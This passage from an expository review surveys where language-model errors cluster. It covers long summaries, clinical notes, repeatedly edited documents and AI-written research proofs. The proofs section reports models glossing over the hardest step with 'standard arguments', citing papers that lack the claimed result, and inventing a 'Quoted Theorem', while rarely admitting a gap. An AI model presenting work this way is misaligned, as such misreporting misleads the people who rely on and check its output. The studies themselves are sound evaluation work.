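Accuracy fell when the model wrote more about each topic. Text covering two topics at 200 words each was 2.3 to 2.9 points more accurate than text covering the same topics at 400 words each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with less reliable ones.

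A summariser works from a source text, so it shouldn't run out of facts in the same way, but it could run out of main points. A model that has to fill 2,000 words may turn to minor details, which are easier to get wrong, or to general remarks that the source doesn't support. Yang and colleagues' results can't distinguish this explanation from the attention account, because both predict weaker endings.

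Other experiments, however, suggest that errors can spread. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes tests in which three models answered questions about obscure subjects. Replacing the first error in an answer halved the number of errors that followed, even if the replacement was also false. Zhao and colleagues had planted the false detail in their test, whereas these models made the first error themselves. A model may make more errors when it builds on its own wrong idea than when it continues from someone else's.

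### Remedies that look the same on average

Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on summaries of 7,000-token documents, with Llama alone as the baseline. The first split the document into chunks of 2,048 tokens, summarised each separately and merged the results. The second used sparse attention, which limits the model to part of the earlier text at each step. The third was a version of Llama with extra training on long outputs. The fourth was a method of choosing words that adjusts how much the model relies on the source rather than on what it learned in training.

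| Method | Mean of first four parts | Last part | Drop (points) | Mean of all five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.743 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 0.722 |
| Summarising in chunks | 0.770 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.766 |
| Sparse attention | 0.760 | 0.69 | 7.0 | 0.746 |
| Training on long outputs | 0.765 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.752 |
| Source-weighted word choice | 0.798 | 0.64 | 15.8 | 0.766 |

Summarising in chunks and source-weighted word choice have the same average score over the whole summary, but their scores for the last part differ widely. Chunking raised that score from 0.64 to 0.75, while source-weighted word choice left it at 0.64 and improved only the earlier parts.

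Looking only at the last part can also mislead. The model with extra training scored lowest, 0.63, in the fourth part, which the drop doesn't show. Its summaries also averaged 3,291 words, about four times as long as Llama's, so each part covered far more text.

Yang and colleagues point out that chunking avoids the problem rather than solving it, since the model never has to write a long text straight from a long document. Summarizing chunks separately could also miss connections between the beginning of a document and its end, and faithfulness scores don't penalize omissions.

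### Newer models and long research reports

The late decline also appears in much newer models, though on tasks very different from summarising. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each task had one correct long answer, such as the product of two matrices or the complement of a DNA sequence, so a program could mark every item without a judge. The models were more accurate early in an answer than later.

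Earlier mistakes predicted later ones in the same answer. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, the following items were right only about half the time. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, Amit and colleagues corrupted or corrected earlier items in the DNA answers and had the model rewrite a later item. Corrupting earlier items reduced the later item's chance of being right by more than correcting them increased it. Length had a separate effect that levelled off early, reaching 95% of its full size by about the 67th item.

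Part of this decline may come from the marking. Amit and colleagues compared each item with the item at the same position in the correct answer, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter is one place off and most count as wrong. They found that a more forgiving way of lining up the answers changed the results on some tasks, but they consider the strict marking more realistic. A summary has no fixed positions, so one missing sentence doesn't make the next one false.

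The evidence on ordinary prose is mixed. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) describes the same late pattern in older models' image descriptions, where objects that aren't in the picture tend to appear towards the end. But *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of model answers. Its rates by position cover answers of up to 12 claims, much shorter than Llama's long summaries.

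In long research reports, whether a sentence is wrong may depend more on the stage of the work that produced it than on its position on the page. "Deep research" systems search the web and write reports with citations, dividing the work among several agents (copies of a model with separate jobs). Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked sentences from three such systems against the material each agent had received. They counted both unsupported statements and faulty citations as mistakes.

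Agents that summarised a single document had the lowest error rates. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 0.9% of the summary sentences they checked from one such system and 14.9% of those from another, which ran on a smaller model. In a third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. These agents ran on different models, so the number of documents can't explain the whole gap.

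The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the report's mistakes. About 31% of these were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model did the checking, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

The results of Hirsch and colleagues support summarising in chunks, since models handle one document at a time well, but they also suggest that the errors may move to the step that joins the pieces. The researchers raised the share of claims with full citation support by 5% when they gave the assembling agent raw extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes and added an instruction not to use uncited information.

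Errors from the joining step can appear anywhere in a report. *DeepFact* (2026) found that 27.0% of the claims it tested in deep research reports were unsupported, excluding claims the researchers had deliberately falsified. Some attributed a result from one experimental set-up to another, or extended a global trend to a region for which there was no evidence.

None of these studies repeats the five-part measurement on long summaries by current models. The end of a long summary deserves some extra checking, especially if the model is small or was asked for a lot of text, but the evidence doesn't justify trusting the beginning.

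### Invented statements in medical notes

Medical notes have named sections, so their errors can be located by section. Doctors often divide a note into what the patient reports, what the examination found, an assessment and a plan. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check notes that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock consultations. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which had used some of the prompts in its own product.

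Each of the 18 experiments had 25 notes, and most used a different prompt or procedure. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They then marked every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

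Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of these were major. The 191 included 82 fabrications and 56 negations, which deny something that came up in the consultation. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned.

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages match 40, 20 and 10 of all 191 hallucinations. If Asgari and colleagues calculated them this way, the plan contained almost half of the 84 major hallucinations.

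The plan tells patients and colleagues what to do, so a false statement there is more likely to affect care and count as major. This may explain the pattern more simply than the late decline seen in long summaries, though the plan does usually come last. Asgari and colleagues don't report how many sentences each section had, so the plan's share of the errors doesn't show how reliable its sentences are. A long section can contain the most errors and still have the lowest error rate. Even so, a doctor with time to check only one section should probably choose the plan, because mistakes there do the most harm.

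The average of 1.47% also hides large differences between experiments. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note, which resembles summarising in chunks. The 25 notes from this experiment were one eighteenth of all the notes but contained 54 hallucinations, 28% of the total. A similar experiment without the extra step led to only nine.

In other medical summaries, the errors are concentrated in even fewer details. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Of the hallucinations, 44.74% were about which side of the body the vessel was on, and another 30.70% were about the name of the reopened vessel. A reader who checked only these two details would find about three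 quarters of the hallucinations.

Nothing in the wording would point the reader to the error, because "left" reads as smoothly as "right". *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on judging medical notes, makes the more general point that hallucinations in modern models tend to be plausible statements that a reader can't verify, rather than obvious inventions.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, hallucination rates in these summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients. A hospital that knows only a system's error rate would usually not know how many of the errors could hurt someone.

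### Omissions leave nothing to notice

Asgari and colleagues found far more omissions than hallucinations. The notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions were major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% compared with 16.7%). But because omissions were so common, there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

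Omissions are harder for a reader to detect than invented statements. A reader may find an invented statement odd, remember something different or look it up, but when a model leaves something out, the text reads just as well without it. If a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin and the note omits it, the note could be word for word the same as a correct note about a patient who never mentioned an allergy. A reader would need to know what was said in the consultation to find the error.

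Spot checks of the note can't find omissions either, since they only test sentences that are there. The reader has to start from the source instead, which takes much more work. The average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript 110, so checking ten random sentences of a note would find about 35% of its hallucinations, while checking ten from the transcript would find about 9% of the omissions.

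The major omissions were also in different places from the false statements. Of these omissions, 55% were details of the patient's current problem, 35% were past illnesses, medicines, and family and social history, and 10% were explanations and plans. A doctor who had learned to check the plan for false statements would therefore miss most of the major omissions.

Clinicians also leave things out of their notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. They also cite an earlier estimate that human-written notes contain one error and four omissions on average. The model set-up with the fewest omissions had 54 in 25 notes, about two per note, none of them major. These figures don't establish that the model's notes were better than the doctors', because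 different people did the counting and may have disagreed about what a note needs to include.

A person's omissions may be easier to interpret than a model's, because people often leave out what they don't know. A model summarising a transcript has all the information it needs, so a gap in its note doesn't mean the information was missing or doubtful.

Readers may also find completeness hard to rate. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares AI-written notes with physicians' notes for patients leaving the emergency department. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored lower for correctness (4.52 vs. 4.90) and patient safety (4.06 vs. 4.50). The gap was narrowest for completeness (4.00 vs. 4.16). The AI notes may have left out little more than the physicians' notes, or the raters may have noticed wrong statements more readily than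 missing ones.

*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) tested a program that looks for errors in bug report summaries. Removed information was harder for the program to identify than added text.

Deep research systems also leave out evidence they have already found. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) scored six systems from 0 to 1 (worst) on how badly they neglected relevant material from their own searches. The scores ran from 0.10 for Salesforce's system to 0.48 for Grok. But Salesforce's system had the highest share of claims cited to the wrong document, 21%, so a system can use its evidence thoroughly and still often misattribute it. Zhan and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke errors, so ordinary use would probably give better results.

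A fixed template can help readers notice some omissions. If every note must have a line for drug allergies, a reader can see when it is blank. Asgari and colleagues told the model to record whether the patient had drug allergies and to write "not mentioned" where the transcript had no information. They added such rules on style and content over four experiments with structured notes, and major omissions fell from 61 to none. Several instructions changed between experiments, so the drop can't be attributed to the template alone.

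Templates help only with information that their designers expected, not with an unusual symptom that has no line of its own. Readers also can't tell from the note alone whether an entry of "not mentioned" is correct. The doctor who saw the patient may still remember a missing symptom and add it when signing the note, but a colleague who reads the note a month later can't check it from memory.

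## Edited documents: a few severe errors in files that otherwise look intact

When a model leaves something out of a medical note, nothing in the note shows that it is missing. Errors are easier to find when a model edits a file, because people usually still have the old version to compare with the new one. But they may not have time to compare them, or may not know the format well enough to judge the differences. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a file survives a series of edits that nobody checks. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of working document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and weaving patterns.

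### An edit and its inverse

Testing models on editing is usually expensive because an expert has to write the correct result for every task. Laban and colleagues avoided this by giving every edit an inverse. The model first edits a file according to an instruction. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it receives the edited file and an instruction to reverse the edit. The two steps make one round trip. A perfect model would return the original file, so the original serves as the answer key.

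One of the files is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the second is to merge those files into one in date order. The model has to copy every entry unchanged. If it changes a $480 payment to $840 during the split, the merged ledger will contain the wrong figure, and comparing it with the original will reveal the error.

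This test can miss some mistakes. If the model puts a payment in the wrong category file but copies it correctly, sorting by date may return it to its proper place, and the round trip will look perfect. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove the first edit was right. It's also unclear from a low score which of the two steps went wrong.

Each test ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with each trip starting from the file that the last one produced. The score after k interactions is the similarity, from 0 to 100, between the original and the file after k/2 round trips. Each of the 310 test environments has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and a set of five to ten edits, which repeat in a new order when they run out. The model also receives related documents that it should ignore, such as the organisation's expense reimbursement policy.

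A model could score 100 by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified 93.8% of them as at least partial attempts at the edit. That figure includes the 16.7% of all steps where the attempt was only partial, which probably made the edit easier to reverse and the scores slightly too high.

### Measuring what a recipe has lost

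Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g alters one character and ruins the recipe, while changing 200 g to 0.2 kg alters more characters and leaves the recipe the same. A program that counts changed characters would rate the harmless edit as worse. General rules about text don't cover how grams convert to kilograms or the fact that the order of an ingredient list doesn't matter.

Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate program for each of the 52 domains. Each program splits the document into parts and compares them with the original's. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. The researchers tested each program by deleting pieces of a document. If 3 of 12 pieces were missing, the score could be no higher than 75. A loss of 25% means a drop of 25 points in this weighted score, which isn't the same as losing a quarter of the words.

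They also tried general-purpose measures on 9,851 of the reconstructed files. The best was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, whose ratings correlated at 0.63 with the domain scores. The correlation fell to 0.47 for files within 20% of the original's length, where damage could not be detected from size. Model judges tended to rate damaged files too highly because the files looked like the originals. A person who skims an edited file for general resemblance to the original could easily make the same mistake.

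### Results for 19 models

The table shows the scores of six of the models.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Over the ten round trips, the three best models lost an average of 25%, and all 19 averaged a 50% loss. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after the first round trip but almost 16 points apart after the tenth, so a single round trip would have been a poor test for choosing between them.

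The averages also hide large differences between domains. Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python code nearly intact. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98 after ten round trips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. A programmer and an editor of sheet music could reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same model.

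Longer files degraded more. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after ten round trips with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

All 19 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores were rising fast. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, released 16 months apart, scored 14.7 and 71.5. Newer models would probably do better, but long tasks remain difficult. *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 document tasks, found that performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of changes over more steps. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) gave 18 models simulated working days of varied office duties, of which editing could be only a part. A day counted as solved only if the model met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the models solved fewer than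 20%.

### Many small errors or a few large ones

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first round trip and 71.5% after the tenth. If it had lost the same share of what remained each time, its score after ten would have been 100 × 0.943^10, or about 56%. Damage accumulated more slowly than that because the loss per round trip shrank, from 5.7 points in the first to 0.6 in the tenth. Losses continued in a longer test, where GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7% after 50 round trips.

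One possible reason for the slowdown is that some files are much more vulnerable than others. If 65% of files never lost anything, and the other 35% lost 16.3% of what they had left on every round trip, the average score would again be 94.3 after one round trip. It would then fall to 79.4 after five and 70.9 after ten, close to the measured 79.4 and 71.5. This mixture is invented, and the good fit doesn't prove it's true, since losses could also slow down because the edits start to repeat or because a model can't delete the same paragraph twice.

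The average also doesn't show whether the damage comes from many small errors or a few large ones. If every file lost 5.7% of its remaining content on each round trip, the average would fall to 56 after ten trips. It would fall to the same level if every file had a 19% chance on each trip of losing 30% of its remaining content, because 0.19 × 0.30 is also 0.057. In the first case, users would see a small loss on every trip, while in the second they would usually see no damage and occasionally lose almost a third of a document.

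Laban and colleagues examined the individual runs and defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures accounted for 81% of the points GPT 5.4 lost, the lowest share of any model, and 86% of those Gemini 3.1 Pro lost. Most of the damage therefore came from a few bad round trips, while others left the file nearly perfect.

The damage varied widely between runs. Gemini lost an average of 19.2 points per run to critical failures and 3.0 to smaller errors, counting every drop and ignoring later recoveries. Only 38.1% of its runs had any critical failure, so those runs lost an average of about 50 points to such failures (19.2 / 0.381). The other 61.9% could have lost at most 4.8 points on average (3.0 / 0.619). Gemini's final score of 80.9 is therefore an average of nearly intact files and badly damaged ones, and few individual files may have scored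 close to it.

The better models had fewer critical failures and had them later. GPT 5.4 had one on the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. By the tenth round trip, 55.2% of runs had had at least one, compared with the 78% expected if the risk had stayed the same for every file and every round trip (1 − 0.861^10). Among runs still free of critical failures, about 10% had their first on each of the first six round trips, compared with about 4% on each of the last four. The environments had about seven edits on average, so the risk fell at roughly the point where the model began repeating edits.

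Another experiment suggests that new kinds of edit cause much of the damage. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its inverse ten times, and its final score was 87.1 (88.5 in their text). With a variety of edits on the same files, its final score was 66.9. The two conditions had scored almost the same after the first round trip.

Of the GPT 5.4 runs that ever had a critical failure, only a quarter had one on the first round trip. A user who checked the file after the first round trip and then stopped checking would have missed the first serious damage in the other three quarters. A model's success at sorting a ledger is also weak evidence that it can convert the same ledger to another currency.

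### Deleted content and altered content

A file can lose points because content is missing (deletion) or because it is present but wrong (corruption). Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients, in the 38 domains where this made sense. Suppose a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 190 and scores 80 out of 100. The missing entries are 5% of the total, so deletion accounts for 5 of the 20 lost points and corruption for the other 15.

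Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The method can understate deletion, because the count stays the same if a model drops ten entries and invents ten others. But when Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type, deletion still made up only 35% across all models.

The change from deletion to corruption makes the damage harder to find. A ledger that has shrunk by half is obviously wrong, and a user can detect even a small deletion by counting the entries. A ledger with altered amounts still has the right number of lines in the right format. If three of its 200 amounts are wrong, a user who checks ten entries at random has only a 14% chance of finding any of them. Comparing the sum of the amounts with the original total would reveal the problem unless the errors cancelled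 out, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong date or payee.

Better models can therefore be harder to check in one respect, even though they do less damage. A user of GPT 4o would soon have noticed that files were disappearing, but someone using Gemini 3.1 Pro might edit several files without trouble and see no reason to look closely at the next.

### What a check of the requested change leaves out

After an edit, a user naturally looks first at the change they asked for. If a manager asks a model to correct one price in a spreadsheet and the price is now correct, the request appears to be complete, but the manager has checked only one cell. That would often be enough with a human assistant, who doesn't retype the other cells to change one. A model that returns a complete new version of a file has to reproduce every part of it, and it can make a mistake in any of them.

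In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three commercial AI products on 170 edits to office files, scoring both the requested change and everything that should have stayed the same. OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but only 42 of the files passed every check. All eight failures were spreadsheets in which a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible. This doesn't make a spreadsheet unusable, as Wu and Wu point out, but it could matter if the hidden sheet held salaries and the user sent the file to a client.

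In the medium tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly in 49 files, but five of these failed for other reasons. None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which each involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and text document. Most of those failures can't be attributed to unrequested changes alone, because the requested changes were incomplete too. But according to the automatic checks, Codex also changed text outside the request in all 49 sets of working files it delivered. Wu and Wu warn that such checks can reject harmless differences, and no independent experts had reviewed the results.

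Readers would not notice some of the reported errors even if they carefully checked the requested item. In one spreadsheet, a product called WorkBuddy reportedly replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number. The current values were correct, but the average would become wrong when someone changed the data. In another task, WorkBuddy correctly changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

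A part of the file that an edit leaves unchanged can also be wrong. One request was to redefine a late flight as one delayed by 15 minutes or more. WorkBuddy updated the rule, but the summary still listed a flight exactly 15 minutes late as on time. A user who compared the old and new files would see nothing wrong with that line, because it hadn't changed.

When several people share a file, a model can erase work that the user never saw. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a paper in order to change its title. Before the agent finishes, a co-author rewrites a passage elsewhere in the file. The agent then saves its older copy of the text with the new title, which erases the co-author's changes. The title is right and the document still compiles (converts to a finished page without errors), so the user has no reason to suspect a problem.

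One reason models preserve Python so well may be that software has tests that check more than the requested change. But *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that several models, including GPT-5.5, often fixed a fault and passed the tests while rewriting much more code than necessary. The extra changes gave reviewers more to read and could introduce faults that the tests didn't cover.

### Whether better tools would prevent the damage

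All four models that Laban and colleagues tested did worse with editing tools than without them, by 6 points on average after ten round trips. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools came from a basic harness (the software through which a model acts on files), which let the models read, write and delete files and run Python code. If much of the damage comes from retyping whole files, such tools should have reduced it.

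The programmer Simon Willison objected to this test on Hacker News, in a discussion headed *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. A model that reads a file and writes it out again is still reproducing the whole text, so Willison called the harness "just round-tripping with an extra step". He recommends tools that replace or insert a short passage and leave the rest alone, but concedes that the better models might have used Python for this.

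The experiment's details partly support the objection. GPT 4.1 and GPT 5.1 used code for only 10% and 15% of their edits and mostly retyped the files. They scored 9.1 and 8.4 points lower with tools than without. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 used code for 45% and 39% of their edits and lost about 3 points each. Four models are too few to settle the question, especially as the two that used more code were also the stronger ones. But the result fits the idea that tools help only when the model uses them to avoid retyping.

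A tool for replacing short passages would still help little with the ledger, because splitting it by category moves every entry. Laban and colleagues left out tasks that a short program could complete, because they wanted the edits to require some understanding of the text. A harness could instead have the model choose a category for each entry and have a program copy the entries unchanged into the matching files. The model could still choose the wrong category, but it couldn't change an entry's amount from $480 to $840.

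Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same researchers, accepts part of the criticism. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and cautions that the harness doesn't represent commercial systems, which can add verification steps and specialised tools. It includes no new measurements of how much these would help.

Other researchers have measured some of these protections. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a harness that finds the parts of a document affected by a request and edits only those. It used 88.5% fewer tokens on average than rewriting whole documents, so the models had far less text to reproduce. It scored 86% for consistency when an edit required changes to cross-references, which suggests that finding every affected part is still difficult. The best models in DELEGATE-52 scored only about 30 on image editing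 after ten round trips. *ConserveEdit* (2026) removed the gradual drift in edited images by locking everything outside the edited region. The hard part was again identifying the right region.

Chen and colleagues put the limits outside the model's control. Before editing begins, their system sets which files the model may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages must stay word for word. If the task is to change a title, the limit might be two lines of one file. A program then saves only edits that stay within these limits.

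They tested this on academic documents with three smaller models, planting faults such as changes to unrelated text. The table shows the results of about 180 attempts per method.

| Method | Tasks completed safely | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 4% | 0 |
| Replacing an exact passage | 26% | 132 |
| Replacing a passage after checking that it hasn't changed | 32% | 120 |
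| Fixed limits written by a model | 89% | 0 |
| Fixed limits that a second model has reviewed | 84% | 0 |

The table shows that editing only a short passage doesn't protect a file against damage from another source, and that limits enforced by a program can stop such damage. It doesn't show how often models cause this damage on their own, because Chen and colleagues planted the faults. In a separate test, they used Git, a common program for combining different versions of a file. Git reports a conflict only when changes overlap, so it merged 176 of 180 edits without reporting one, and 123 planted faults went through.

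These limits work best when an edit should leave most of the file alone, and they can't show whether the permitted change is correct. In *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, a reply to the DELEGATE-52 paper, Julien Danjou argues that programmers should use the automatic checks they already have, since they built them to catch the severe errors that confident people sometimes make. Danjou admits that those checks mainly test form. A dose that changes from 5 mg to 50 mg passes them all, because both values meet the program's criteria for a valid dose.

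## Research proofs: careful on routine steps, vague on the hardest one

A mathematical proof with one false step may prove nothing. If 39 of a proof's 40 necessary steps are correct, its average reliability is 97.5% but the theorem remains unproved, so the reader needs to know how reliable the weakest step is. In June 2026, about 30 mathematicians refereed AI-written proofs for research problems, and their reports show where the weakest steps tended to be.

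### Problems with unpublished answers

The referees worked for First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that the answers must be unpublished because AI systems search the literature so well that a test with published answers can't show whether a system solved a problem or found its solution.

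The first batch, in February 2026, had ten questions, each with a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Anyone could try them for a week, and there was no formal grading. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it could be hard to tell how much people had helped the AI. OpenAI said in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, as judged by humans.

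For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from fields such as metric geometry, probability and computability theory, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They also wrote down in advance what was new in each proof and how hard they thought it was.

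Four systems had 24 hours each and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were academic teams' harnesses, programs that call models many times and use some of the calls to check the work. One harness, ProofCouncil, gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

The referees saw each solution under an animal name and didn't know which system had written it. Two or three of them read each one, and the editors used their reports to assign one of four grades. "Essentially flawless" meant that any disagreements were about style. "Minor revisions" meant a few errors that an expert could readily correct, "major revisions" meant a flaw that needed significant work, and "reject" meant a strategy with no clear way to fix it. A referee who hesitated between minor and major revisions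 had to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician's correction without seeing it. A correct and comprehensible solution received at least "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were bad.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
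| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two grades counted as a pass, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which came from the geometer Larry Guth.

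These rates don't carry over to everyday mathematics, because the organisers chose problems that several leading models had failed in short trials. Timeouts also corrupted some of Momus's runs. The referees may have missed errors in the solutions they passed, because they had only two days together for work that usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

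### Long on the easy part, short on the hard one

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly commented on the AI solutions' tendency to work through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult steps. Some solutions stated that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" without giving those arguments. Others cited papers that didn't contain the result.

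One problem was to determine whether a symmetry between certain parts of a matroid, a structure that generalises the idea of independent vectors, extends to a much larger collection of geometric objects built from it. The contributors, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, had divided the work into three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing the extended symmetry, and verifying that it always produces an object of the right kind. They estimated that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of managing the first two steps, but only a 40–50% chance of giving a clear and correct verification.

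The referees all rejected ChatGPT's solution to this problem, though they found it generally lucid and readable. It covered easy material at length but gave only one vague paragraph to the most crucial step, which needed substantial justification. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments that weren't sufficient and cited several books and papers that are important in the field but irrelevant to the claim. ProofCouncil's solution also had a major gap, at a step it presented as a known fact. Of its two citations there, one proved a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the "fact" was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and it isn't in the literature.

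A second problem was whether a certain randomly evolving system can have more than one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution over its states that the evolution leaves unchanged. ChatGPT correctly showed that such a distribution exists, which is fairly easy. To show that there is only one, it cited a result as holding for every starting state, but the result holds only for almost every starting state.

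In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Two different invariant distributions could occupy separate sets of states, each with probability zero under the other. A result about almost every state under the first distribution would then leave out all the states the second occupies, so it couldn't rule the second out. ChatGPT's solution had labelled this property the "key point". The editors noted that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

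On Guth's problem, ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper has no such statement. The invented theorem was essentially the one ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the solution followed trivially, and all three referees noticed.

In the probability problem, ChatGPT relied on two lemmas that its cited sources don't contain. The referees pointed out that a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply a version of an open conjecture. They thought that conjecture was probably at least as hard as another that mathematicians have only partly settled in almost 40 years. The solution therefore treated this lemma as known, though it might have been harder to prove than anything else in the solution.

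Routine steps, by contrast, sometimes get far more detail than they need. In a combinatorics problem, the UCLA system explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. In another solution, it proved statements that the referees said no mathematician would have bothered to prove. Momus once spent most of an attempted proof verifying a condition it didn't need, and the statement it was trying to prove was false.

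Part of this pattern is to be expected, because a system that can do everything except the hardest step, and still writes a full-length answer, will be thorough everywhere else. The prompt may also have encouraged it. OpenAI instructed the model to give a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and not to return until it had a complete proof, which left it no permitted way to report that it couldn't prove a step.

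The editors' summaries of the 22 failed solutions fit this explanation. They note that at least five of the 17 from the three harnesses included an open admission that the solution was partial, but they mention no such admission in ChatGPT's five. For example, ProofCouncil's attempt at Guth's problem made some real progress and stated clearly that it hadn't established the main result. When a solution included an admission like this, the referees knew at once which part was missing. The numbers are small, though, and the summaries may leave out some admissions.

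### Detail as a matter of style

Abouzaid and colleagues describe what the referees noticed, but they didn't measure how much space each solution gave to easy and hard steps. Other evidence suggests that AI systems also spell out the basics when their proofs are right. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had established before each one. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13% in the standard English translation of Euclid's proofs. The translated proofs averaged 314 words, while the models' averages ranged from 375 to 702.

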